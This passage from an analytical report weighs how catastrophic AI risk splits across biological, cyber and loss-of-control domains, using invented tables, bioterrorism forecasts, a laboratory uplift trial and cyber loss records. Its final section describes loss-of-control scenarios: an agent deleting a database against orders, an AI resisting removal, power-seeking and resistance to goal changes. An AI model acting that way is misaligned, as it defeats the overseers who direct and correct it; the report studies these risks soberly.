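|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| 1 | 49% | 24% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 61% | 59% |
| 2 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

At an s of 1, the top three hazards lose their majority once the list reaches 22 entries. At an s of about 1.4 or more, they keep it however long the list becomes. Premise 2 could therefore be true or false depending on a fairly small difference in steepness, even if biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are the three largest hazards. Premise 3, that the remainder adds up to little, needs an even steeper curve. At an s of 1.5, the top three hold a clear majority, but the remainder is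 still 30% of the total with 24 hazards and 39% with 1,000.

The last column depends on how small terms add up. When s is 1 and the largest hazard counts as 1, the third and fourth hazards add 1/3 + 1/4, which is more than a half. The fifth to eighth add at least 1/8 each, so they also total more than a half, as do the ninth to sixteenth. Every doubling of the list adds at least another half, so the hazards outside the top three eventually outweigh the top three by any multiple. Their total grows even faster when s is below 1. When s is above 1, later doublings add less and less, and the share outside the top three approaches a limit of 41% of the total at an s of 1.5 and 17% at an s of 2.

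Real risk can't grow without limit, because the number of people who can die is finite. But if s is 1 or less, the combined share of the small hazards keeps growing as the list gets longer, until the pattern ends or the hazards run out. A short list therefore overstates the top three's share, even if every figure on it is correct.

Nobody has measured s for AI hazards. Measuring it would require the expected loss from many hazards, including the minor ones that most lists leave out, at the same threshold and over the same period. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to use. Expert surveys give probabilities for the hazards they list, but these are judgements, and the risk from unlisted hazards is even more uncertain. The expected loss from each hazard also depends heavily on its rarest and largest events, which are hard to estimate. Estimates of the tail exponent for epidemics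 range from 0.34 to 1.05, even with data from dozens of real epidemics.

Kinds of hazard need not differ in size as much as single events do, as the example of the ten equal hazards shows, so a power law fitted to individual wars may not describe how risk is divided among domains. Newman's formulas imply that if sizes follow a power law with exponent α, the ranked sizes fall roughly as 1/i^s, where i is the rank and s is 1/(α − 1). Clauset's α of 1.53 for individual wars gives an s of about 1.9, at which the largest three of 24 wars would account for about 82% of the total.

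Steinhardt's data are more relevant to the argument because he sorted his events by kind. Of the 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population, 33 were wars, 28 were famines and 15 were epidemics. Together these make up 89% of the events, which supports the idea that large disasters come from few sources. But he used only five kinds, so any three would make up 60% even if all five were equally common. He also counted events rather than deaths. The mix has changed over time too. Nine of the famines occurred in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second, so a forecaster in 1950 who projected the earlier shares forward would have greatly overestimated famine.

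### Category width and double counting

The number of categories is a choice, and it changes the result. In another invented example, total risk is 100,000 expected deaths, and three authors divide it differently:

| Division | Entries, in thousands of expected deaths | Share of the three largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Biological 30, loss of control 20, cyber 10, eight others at 5 each | 60% |
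| Four of the others merged as "damage to democracy" | Biological 30, loss of control 20, damage to democracy 20, cyber 10, four others at 5 each | 70% |
| Biological split by type of attacker, loss of control split into sudden and gradual | Three biological entries at 10 each, two loss-of-control entries at 10 each, cyber 10, eight others at 5 each | 30% |

The danger is the same in every row, but the three largest entries make up between 30% and 70% of it. Cyberattacks drop out of the top three in the second row.

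The combined share of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks is steadier, at 60% in all three rows, because merging or splitting categories on one side of the boundary between these domains and the remainder moves no deaths to the other side. That is a good reason to state the concentration claim about fixed domains, but the share still depends on where the boundary is drawn. If an author follows Chin in separating gradual from sudden loss of control, and counts the gradual kind in the remainder, the three domains' share falls to 50%.

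Historians of war face the same problem. In their paper on conflicts, Cirillo and Taleb note that names such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War combine many separate conflicts into one very large one, which can make the distant past look bloodier. They considered cutting long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years but saw no justification for choosing 25 over 17. Instead, they treated every death toll as imprecise and repeated the analysis thousands of times with varied or missing data. The tail exponent barely changed, which gives some confidence in it, but nobody can run such a test on categories of AI hazard that have no events in them.

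Overlap between domains causes a different error. Suppose that an AI system escapes human control and releases a pathogen. A specialist in biological weapons may count the deaths as biological, and a specialist in AI control may count them as loss of control. In the following example, total risk is one million expected deaths:

| Scenario | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| People release a pathogen with the help of AI | 200,000 |
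| An uncontrolled AI releases a pathogen | 300,000 |
| An uncontrolled AI kills by other means | 200,000 |
| Cyberattack | 50,000 |
| Everything else | 250,000 |

Each specialist can truthfully report a share of 50%. Adding cyberattacks at 5% and everything else at 25% gives a total of 130%. Scaling the figures back to 100% doesn't fix the error, because the pathogen scenario still counts twice. The three domains then appear to hold 81% of the risk when they hold 75%. Overlap can also make the risk look less concentrated than it is. For example, two authors might both count a war in which states use biological weapons, one as biological risk and the other as part of the remainder.

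One way to prevent this is to assign each scenario to the domain of the first step at which AI changed the course of events, and count its deaths only there. If a terrorist gets advice from a chatbot on making a pathogen, the deaths count as biological. If an AI escapes control and then obtains a pathogen, they count as loss of control. Under this rule, loss of control accounts for 50% of the risk in the example, biological weapons for 20%, cyberattacks for 5% and everything else for 25%.

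The rule gives the biological domain a 20% share even though pathogens cause half of the expected deaths, so making pathogens harder to obtain could prevent far more deaths than that share suggests. An author can publish a second breakdown by weapon, but figures from the two breakdowns can't be added together.

The first step may also be minor and remote. Bales raises the case of an AI takeover of a society already weakened by other AI harms. The first-step rule assigns all the deaths in that case to the remainder, while a last-step rule would assign them to loss of control. Both rules avoid double counting, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the concentration claim. An author therefore needs to choose a rule before making the estimates, since it is easy afterwards to pick the one that favours a preferred answer.

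Steinhardt's historical count shows how hard it is to apply any rule consistently. He left out genocides because many happened during wars, whose death tolls already include them. He acknowledges that the Taiping Rebellion still appears twice, as a war and as a famine. He also notes that most deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas came from disease, although the colonisation was a conquest. Forecasters will struggle to separate the causes of future events if historians can't do so neatly for past ones.

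### How the threshold can reverse the ranking

A domain with frequent moderate disasters can account for most of the risk when the threshold for a catastrophe is low, and very little when it is high. In the next table, both domains follow power laws. The chance of a deadly cyberattack falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, while the chance of a biological attack falls only about threefold. The numbers are invented, and the shares compare only these two domains.

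| Threshold (deaths) | Chance of a cyber catastrophe in ten years | Chance of a biological catastrophe in ten years | Cyber share | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 2% | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.63% | 76% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.02% | 0.063% | 24% | 76% |
| 10 million | 0.002% | 0.02% | 9% | 91% |

The curves for cyber and biological attacks cross at 100,000 deaths. Cyberattacks cause more of the expected catastrophes below that threshold, and biological attacks cause more above it. METR's threshold of thousands of deaths is below the crossing, and the million deaths in the survey of 272 experts is above it. Two groups using those thresholds could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still rank cyber and biological risks in opposite orders.

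The reversal depends on measuring risk by the number of catastrophes. If risk is instead measured by expected deaths, and no event can kill more than 100 million people, biological attacks lead at every threshold. Even with the threshold at 1,000 deaths, they carry about 12,600 expected deaths over the ten years, compared with about 2,500 for cyberattacks.

The ranking of real disasters changes in a similar way. Wars are the most common kind in Steinhardt's larger set of 85 events, at 39%. When he kept only events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, he was left with eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Part of the change comes from the time limit, which removes long wars, and 17 events are too few to support precise shares. The smaller set has no forced labour or natural disasters, so the share of the top three kinds rises from 89% to 100%.

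The death toll also depends on the type of war. Clauset and colleagues use a count of 191 civil wars and 38 wars between states since 1946. The average civil war killed about 21,000 people in battle, and the average war between states killed about 93,000, so civil wars account for 83% of the wars but only about 53% of the battle deaths. Clauset and colleagues find that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, whereas wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. A planner worried about another war on the scale of 1939–45 would therefore concentrate on wars between states, even though civil wars are far more common.

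## Biological and cyber attacks: how large the worst cases could be

In the last invented example, cyberattacks were the larger risk at low thresholds and biological attacks at high ones, because the chance of a biological attack fell more slowly as the death toll rose. There is good reason to expect a similar pattern in reality. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so the harm can keep growing after the attacker has stopped, whereas the harm from a cyberattack usually shrinks as engineers repair the damage.

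### How an epidemic outgrows the attack

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If an attacker infects ten people and R stays at 2, new cases double with each round of infection and reach about 10 million in the twentieth round. If R stays at 1.5, the same attack leads to about 33,000 new cases in the twentieth round. If quarantine and other measures hold R at 0.9, the outbreak dies out after about 100 infections in total.

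Real epidemics slow down as people become immune, avoid each other or get vaccinated. The range of outcomes is still enormous, which helps explain why deaths from past epidemics are so heavy-tailed. If an agent doesn't spread between people, its death toll depends much more on what the attacker can do directly.

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets only a loose upper bound on the risk. If the true chance of an attack were 6% a year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of fifty years without one. The central forecasts below are all lower than 6%, so we can't use the historical record to choose between them.

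### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) to forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%. The researchers also asked how the risk would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached certain scores or abilities. The median expert forecast rose to 1.5% if an LLM matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. Over ten years, a constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

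*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. In an earlier tournament, however, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts for biological catastrophe and extinction, except for natural pathogens, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* That tournament concerned much worse events, so the two groups may agree about epidemics with 100,000 deaths and still disagree about the deadliest events, which matter most for expected deaths.

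Most experts in the 2025 study did not expect an LLM to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was by then closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But the early result could also be a reason to think the test is a worse guide to danger than they had thought.

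The median expert in the study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private, and major economies required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points) but do little to reduce the 0.3% risk that existed before.

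These are opinions about safeguards that work as described, and they don't cover models whose developers publish the weights. The biological share of AI risk also depends on whether it is measured before or after safeguards. AI adds nearly one percentage point a year without safeguards and a tenth of a point with them, so biological risk gets almost ten times as much weight when measured before safeguards.

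### Righetti's model

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, tries to show where such numbers could come from. It covers only attacks in which a lone person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It leaves out states, larger organisations and biological agents that don't spread between people.

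The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the rate at which such people would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and the average number of deaths in such an epidemic.

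Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two tests. In one controlled trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. In another, it helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The table gives his inputs for the first four quantities and the expected number of attacks calculated from them.

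| Group | People with the means | Could make a virus (now / with AI) | Would get past the obstacles | Would try each year, per million (now / with AI) | Expected attacks a year (now / with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% / 40% | 65% | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.0059 / 0.0117 |
| Other science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% / 11% | 26% | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.0016 / 0.0343 |
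| Everyone else with the means | 200 million | 0.1% / 1% | 26% | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.0005 / 0.0104 |

In the first row, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 people who could carry out an attack today. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they account for 0.0059 attacks a year. Together, the three rows give one attack about every 126 years now and one about every 18 years with AI.

Righetti thinks a fifth of these attacks would become epidemics, which gives an annual risk of 0.16% now and 1.1% with AI. His published results are slightly lower, at 0.15% and 1.05%, because they are medians from simulations in which every input varied.

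He puts the average death toll of such an epidemic at 2.5 million. Multiplying this by the annual risk gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year now and 28,000 with AI. His medians are 2,000 and 14,000, well below the averages, because a few simulations have enormous death tolls. He values the difference between the medians, 12,000 deaths a year, at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life.

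In Righetti's simulations, AI increases the number of people capable of an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. Biologists carry out about three-quarters of the simulated attacks now but a fifth with AI, when science graduates, a much larger group, carry out most of them.

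AI would therefore change the total much only if it helped people who are neither expert nor very persistent. Righetti estimates that of those who would put a month's effort into such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year.

The rate of attempts is the weakest input to Righetti's estimate. He found about two cases in thirty years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon had one been available, and he also looked at other rare violence, such as attempts to kill American presidents. His ranges for the rate of attempts by biologists and by science graduates run from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times it. Better tests of AI models can't narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty is about what people want to do. His 90% range for the annual risk with AI is therefore wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

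Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year now and 0.6% with AI, with about 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths respectively. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't an independent check because the reviewers had read the report's reasoning before they answered.

The size of the worst epidemics matters as much as their frequency. Most of the sources Righetti used to estimate the average death toll imply 1 to 4.5 million deaths, and much of that comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such epidemics, the averages fall to 0.4 to 1.1 million. The forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought people were far less likely to cause an epidemic that large than the history of natural epidemics suggests.

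Righetti also considers a future in which AI or other tools help identify dangerous new viruses. He raises the average toll per epidemic in that case to 10 million deaths, with a 90% range that reaches 100 million. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, almost entirely because epidemics are larger. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%.

### The laboratory trial

Righetti's second scenario assumes that AI can teach laboratory skills, and a large trial has since tested a version of that assumption. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for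 eight weeks on tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

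Other results look better for the LLMs. In the LLM group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. The LLM group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and the LLM users' confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

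In Righetti's model, if LLMs made every group 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 0.21%. At the top of the trial's range, it would be 0.39%. Both are well below the 1.05% in his scenario with AI. Assuming the same gain for biologists with PhDs probably overstates the risk, since they need the help least.

The effect could also be larger than the trial found. Participants had only a four-hour course in using LLMs, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, and their tasks were simpler than a complete project, so the success rates are weak evidence of how many people could complete one outside a trial.

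Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was 27% success with LLMs and 12% without. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%. All three groups expected the LLMs to help more than they did.

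The same people estimated the risk in 2028 of an outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results. Among the 65 who answered again three months later, it fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The drop in the median is small compared with the disagreement among them. In the first survey, a quarter answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more.

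A small change is reasonable, because laboratory skill is only one of the factors and the forecasters expect models to improve. They gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to suppose that a later trial finds 25% success with LLMs and 5% without. For a repeat of the trial, they predicted LLM success rates of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the large effect in Righetti's scenario is some years away. There is some reason to doubt these predictions, because forecasters have also expected models to pass written tests much later than they did.

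The forecasts have now been wrong in opposite directions. In 2025, forecasters underestimated how well LLMs would answer virologists' questions, and then overestimated how much LLMs would help beginners in a laboratory. This suggests giving less weight to the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% in the earlier study, which depended on a score in a written test. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, a model had already reached that score, and their forecasters still put the risk at 0.3%. (Righetti is a co-author of both the earlier study and the trial, so this evidence is less independent than it looks. But the trial went against the expectations that he had helped to collect.)

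### What limits deaths from cyberattacks

Malicious software can also spread without further effort from the attacker, often much faster than a disease. But it damages machines, which engineers can disconnect, wipe and restore from backups. Once someone fixes the flaw that the software exploits, others can easily copy the fix. Targets also differ in their equipment, software and manual fallbacks, so an attack that disables one power station may not work on another.

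A cyberattack kills people only if it interrupts something that keeps them alive, and for long enough to matter. As a rough calculation, if 1% of a population dies each year, about 27 in every million people die on an average day. If an attack on the power supply of 10 million people doubled their death rate for ten days, it would cause about 2,700 additional deaths, enough to meet METR's threshold of thousands of deaths. To cause a million additional deaths at the same doubled rate, an attack would have to affect 365 million people for 100 days.

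Worse disruption lowers that figure. If the lack of clean water, medicine and food raised the death rate tenfold, 100 days without them would kill a million people in a population of about 40 million. This would be a catastrophe by any definition, but the estimate assumes that nobody restores basic services or brings in outside help for more than three months.

Several things could make such an assumption less far-fetched:

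- Many utilities and hospitals may use the same software, so that one flaw exposes all of them at once.
- Services depend on each other. Water pumps and hospitals need electricity, and so do the people who are trying to repair the grid.
- An attack may destroy physical equipment that takes months to replace.
- Attackers with capable AI may find new flaws faster than defenders repair the old ones, so that each recovery meets another attack.

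AI would matter most in the last of these, because it would remove the main reason damage from cyberattacks shrinks with time. That case depends on AI helping attackers more than defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. A cyberattack might also lead to a war, but most of the deaths would then come from weapons and would count as cyber deaths only under a first-step rule.

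### Financial losses on record and in scenarios

The harm from cyberattacks is mostly financial rather than loss of life, and Murray and colleagues measure it in dollars. In September 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. Researchers at the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The attack affected about 5,000 businesses, mostly through delays in the company's supply chain.

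NotPetya did $11.9 billion of damage in 2023 dollars. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, which covers a 25-year period, puts that loss well below the average for a cyber catastrophe. The last event above the average was the StormWorm malware of 2007, at $16 billion. This record shows no sign that the largest attacks have become more costly as societies have grown more dependent on computers. None of these losses is near the $100 billion threshold in the survey of 272 experts.

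Insurers' scenarios are far more costly than any recorded attack. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system that disrupts businesses worldwide. They estimated the lost economic output over five years at $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across three levels of severity, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Even the lowest estimate is more than a hundred times the cost of StormWorm.

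Lloyd's gives the three levels probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over five years, which add up to about 3.9%, with an expected loss of $140 billion. But it also describes the mildest as a one-in-30-year event, which fits 3.32% a year much better than 3.32% over five years. The chance of any of the three happening in a given year could therefore be about 0.8% or 3.9%, depending on which description is right. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* adds that the British government has also studied attacks on the financial system and considers a catastrophic one unlikely. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject, since over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums go through its market.

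The same team later modelled a pandemic, which allows a fairer comparison than most. Lloyd's (2024) estimates that a pandemic would cause losses of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $13.6 trillion and an expected loss of $396 billion. Dividing the expected loss by the average gives a probability of a pandemic of about 2.9%. The payments attack is more likely, at 3.9%, but its expected loss is only about a third as large.

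The ranking of the two scenarios also changes with the threshold, as it did in the invented example. At $1 trillion, the cyberattack is more likely. The published figures imply that a middle-level cyberattack costs about $9.5 trillion, so only the middle and worst levels exceed $7 trillion, with a combined probability of 0.6%. The pandemic is nearly five times as likely to exceed that threshold. Neither scenario is about AI, and the pandemic could be natural, so these figures show how the tails differ in shape but not how much AI adds to either risk.

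### Yearly totals and single events

A type of risk can cause large financial losses every year without producing a catastrophe. People reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the total for 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert expects reported losses in 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

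These losses come from a very large number of separate crimes, so almost none of them would qualify as catastrophic under a law that counts single incidents, as California's does. If losses rise evenly between the years that the panel forecast, they total about $310 billion from 2026 to 2031 with rapid AI progress and $215 billion with slow progress. The difference of about $95 billion is a rough measure of the losses that faster AI progress would add. It is almost as large as the loss from one event at the $100 billion threshold, though no single crime would come close to that amount. The true totals are higher because many victims don't report their losses.

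Many of the forecasters thought that deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, would be a main cause of the increase. Whether this is a cyberattack is debatable, because a criminal who persuades someone to transfer money hasn't necessarily broken into anything. An author could reasonably classify the crime as fraud and count it in the remainder. Much of the best-documented growth in "cyber" losses might then fall outside the cyber domain.

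Righetti's $100 billion a year is similar in size to these totals, but the losses would come from rare epidemics. Under his scenario with AI, about 99 years in 100 would pass without a lone attacker starting one. In the remaining year, an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, a loss of about $22 trillion at his value per life. Fraud losses occur every year, so a government can budget for them and see whether they are growing, but it gets no such feedback about epidemics until one happens.

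### What the AI systems of 2026 change

The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's judgement about Astra suggest that AI systems quickly became better at carrying out cyberattacks in 2026. The institute's panel was aware of this trend, and some members took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI systems already had dangerous capabilities. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

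Actual disruption has lagged behind. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people forecast whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. Even a two-hour outage or a loss of $1 million could count as disruption. The forecasters' final probability was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened. However, an attack counted only if a government or a major company attributed it to a state and there were credible reports that AI had played a substantial part, which excluded attacks by criminals and attacks that nobody traced.

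There was also reason to take the possibility seriously, since Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. But spies tend to leave systems running to keep their access, and a state that can break in may choose to cause damage only in a war. Six quiet months are therefore better evidence of what states intend than of how large the worst case could be.

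The evidence so far suggests that AI first makes cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent, which increases total yearly losses and the number of moderately large events. Concluding that AI has also raised the limit on deaths would take much stronger evidence, such as cases in which defenders could not restore essential services for weeks because new attacks kept coming. None of the losses above came from such a case.

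### Thresholds at which each domain could hold a large share

A definition that accepts either deaths or money can treat biological and cyber attacks very unevenly. At Righetti's value per life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,400 deaths, and a million deaths are equivalent to almost $9 trillion. The financial threshold in the survey of 272 experts was therefore nearly 90 times lower than the threshold for deaths, and it is the one a cyberattack would be likely to pass.

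The next table compares the estimates. Except for the right-hand figures in the biological column, they measure the risk from any cause, not the risk AI adds. The biological figures cover only lone attackers and very small groups.

| Threshold for one event | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Has happened several times | 0.15% a year now, 1.05% with AI |
| $100 billion | 0.8% or 3.9% a year, from the payments scenario of Lloyd's | Close to the same, since an epidemic with 10,000 deaths counts as $88 billion |
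| One million deaths | No estimate, but it would need months without basic services for tens of millions of people | About 0.08% a year now, 0.5% with AI |

The last biological figures are approximate. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If each tenfold step counts equally, the middle of that range is a million, so roughly half of the epidemics in his estimate would kill more than a million people.

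At thresholds of $1 billion or a few dozen deaths, cyberattacks probably cause more of the expected catastrophes than biological attacks do. The same panel of experts partly supports this, since it most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the likely source of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Those errors fall outside the biological, cyber and loss-of-control domains, so cyberattacks could cause more of the total than biological attacks at this threshold even if the three domains don't make up most of it.

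Cyberattacks could still make up a large share of the risk at the $100 billion threshold, but only if something like the payments scenario is realistic. Modern economies share a few critical systems, which supports this scenario, but the largest attacks in The Loop's 25-year record did not become more costly after 2007. If that record is the better guide, biological attacks make up the larger share at $100 billion and above, and cyberattacks mostly cause frequent losses below that threshold.

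If only attacks that kill at least a million people count, the cyber share is probably small unless attackers can prevent repairs for months. Biological attacks could then make up a large share of the risk from misuse, whether one counts events or expected deaths. The size of that share depends mainly on how many people would attempt an attack and whether the safeguards that the experts rated highly would work as well as they expect. The trial tested neither.

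The evidence on attacks that kill 100 million people is thin for biology as well. That death toll is the top of Righetti's 90% range even when AI helps to identify new viruses, and the forecasters in his survey considered human-caused epidemics of that size much less likely than history suggests. Biological attacks could still make up most of the misuse risk at that scale, because a small group has almost no other way to kill so many people. But that claim would depend on pathogens worse than any that people are known to have made, and nobody has good data on how likely those are.

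## Loss of control: what the category covers and how likely it is thought to be

Of the three domains, loss of control is the one in which authors describe a takeover by AI systems that permanently ends human power. That would be worse than an epidemic that killed 100 million people, which almost 99% of humanity would survive. But people also use the term for much smaller events, such as an AI agent that exceeds its permissions for an hour before someone switches it off. The domain's share of catastrophic risk depends on which of these events an author counts.

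### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed meaning of "loss of control". They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from laws and policy documents. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in failures of critical infrastructure, and one each in a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

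They plotted the 12 scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From the plot they derived three degrees:

| Degree | What it covers | Example | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | A coding agent deletes a database although its user told it to change nothing | 0 |
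| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of systems that hospitals and ports rely on, and resists removal | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole | Human extinction | 4 |

The database deletion was a real event in 2025. The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues conclude that events below it fall outside loss of control as the literature uses the term, since the least costly of their 12 scenarios costs $30 billion. That scenario would exceed California's threshold but not the $100 billion one used in the survey of 272 experts.

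The plot's two axes, severity and persistence, show the same information, because Stix and colleagues gave each scenario a single economic damage figure for both. The scale therefore cannot separately represent an AI system that people struggle to stop but that does little damage. The number of scenarios of each degree does not indicate how likely that degree is, and they chose not to estimate probability. They point out that extinction may be over-represented because it is easy to price.

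The domains their 12 scenarios fall into depend heavily on whether each is classified by its first step or its last. If it is the first, all 12 belong to loss of control. If it is the last, the two pandemics become biological and the cybersecurity incident becomes cyber. The war, the economic disruption and the manipulation, a quarter of the list, would then fall outside all three domains, even though an AI system out of human control causes them too.

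### The European and Californian definitions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), on general-purpose AI, defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. Read literally, the definition covers the deleted database, because the user failed to direct the agent reliably. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading because the code deals only with systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading is probably what the drafters meant, but it gives no number for the smallest incident that counts.

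California's SB 53 does set numerical limits, which apply to single incidents. It defines the danger by what a model does, such as evading its developer's control, while the European definition is about what people can no longer do.

Suppose a country lets AI systems run its power grid, and after twenty years nobody can run it without them. No model has evaded anyone's control and there has been no single incident, so the case falls outside California's definition. Whether it falls within the European one depends on whether the country still has "the ability to shut down" the systems when doing so would cause a disaster.

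The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter than the European code's in another way, because it covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If a company lost control of its agents for a week and then stopped them, that would count as loss of control under the European code but probably not under the report's definition.

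### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

The usual account of how loss of control leads to mass harm starts with a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A system that plans well may therefore seek power and resist correction, whatever its goals are, whereas contamination from a damaged nuclear reactor doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

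Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this account into six conditions and estimated the probability that all of them would hold by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same conditions to a group of superforecasters. Each running product in the table is the probability that every condition up to that row holds.

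| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
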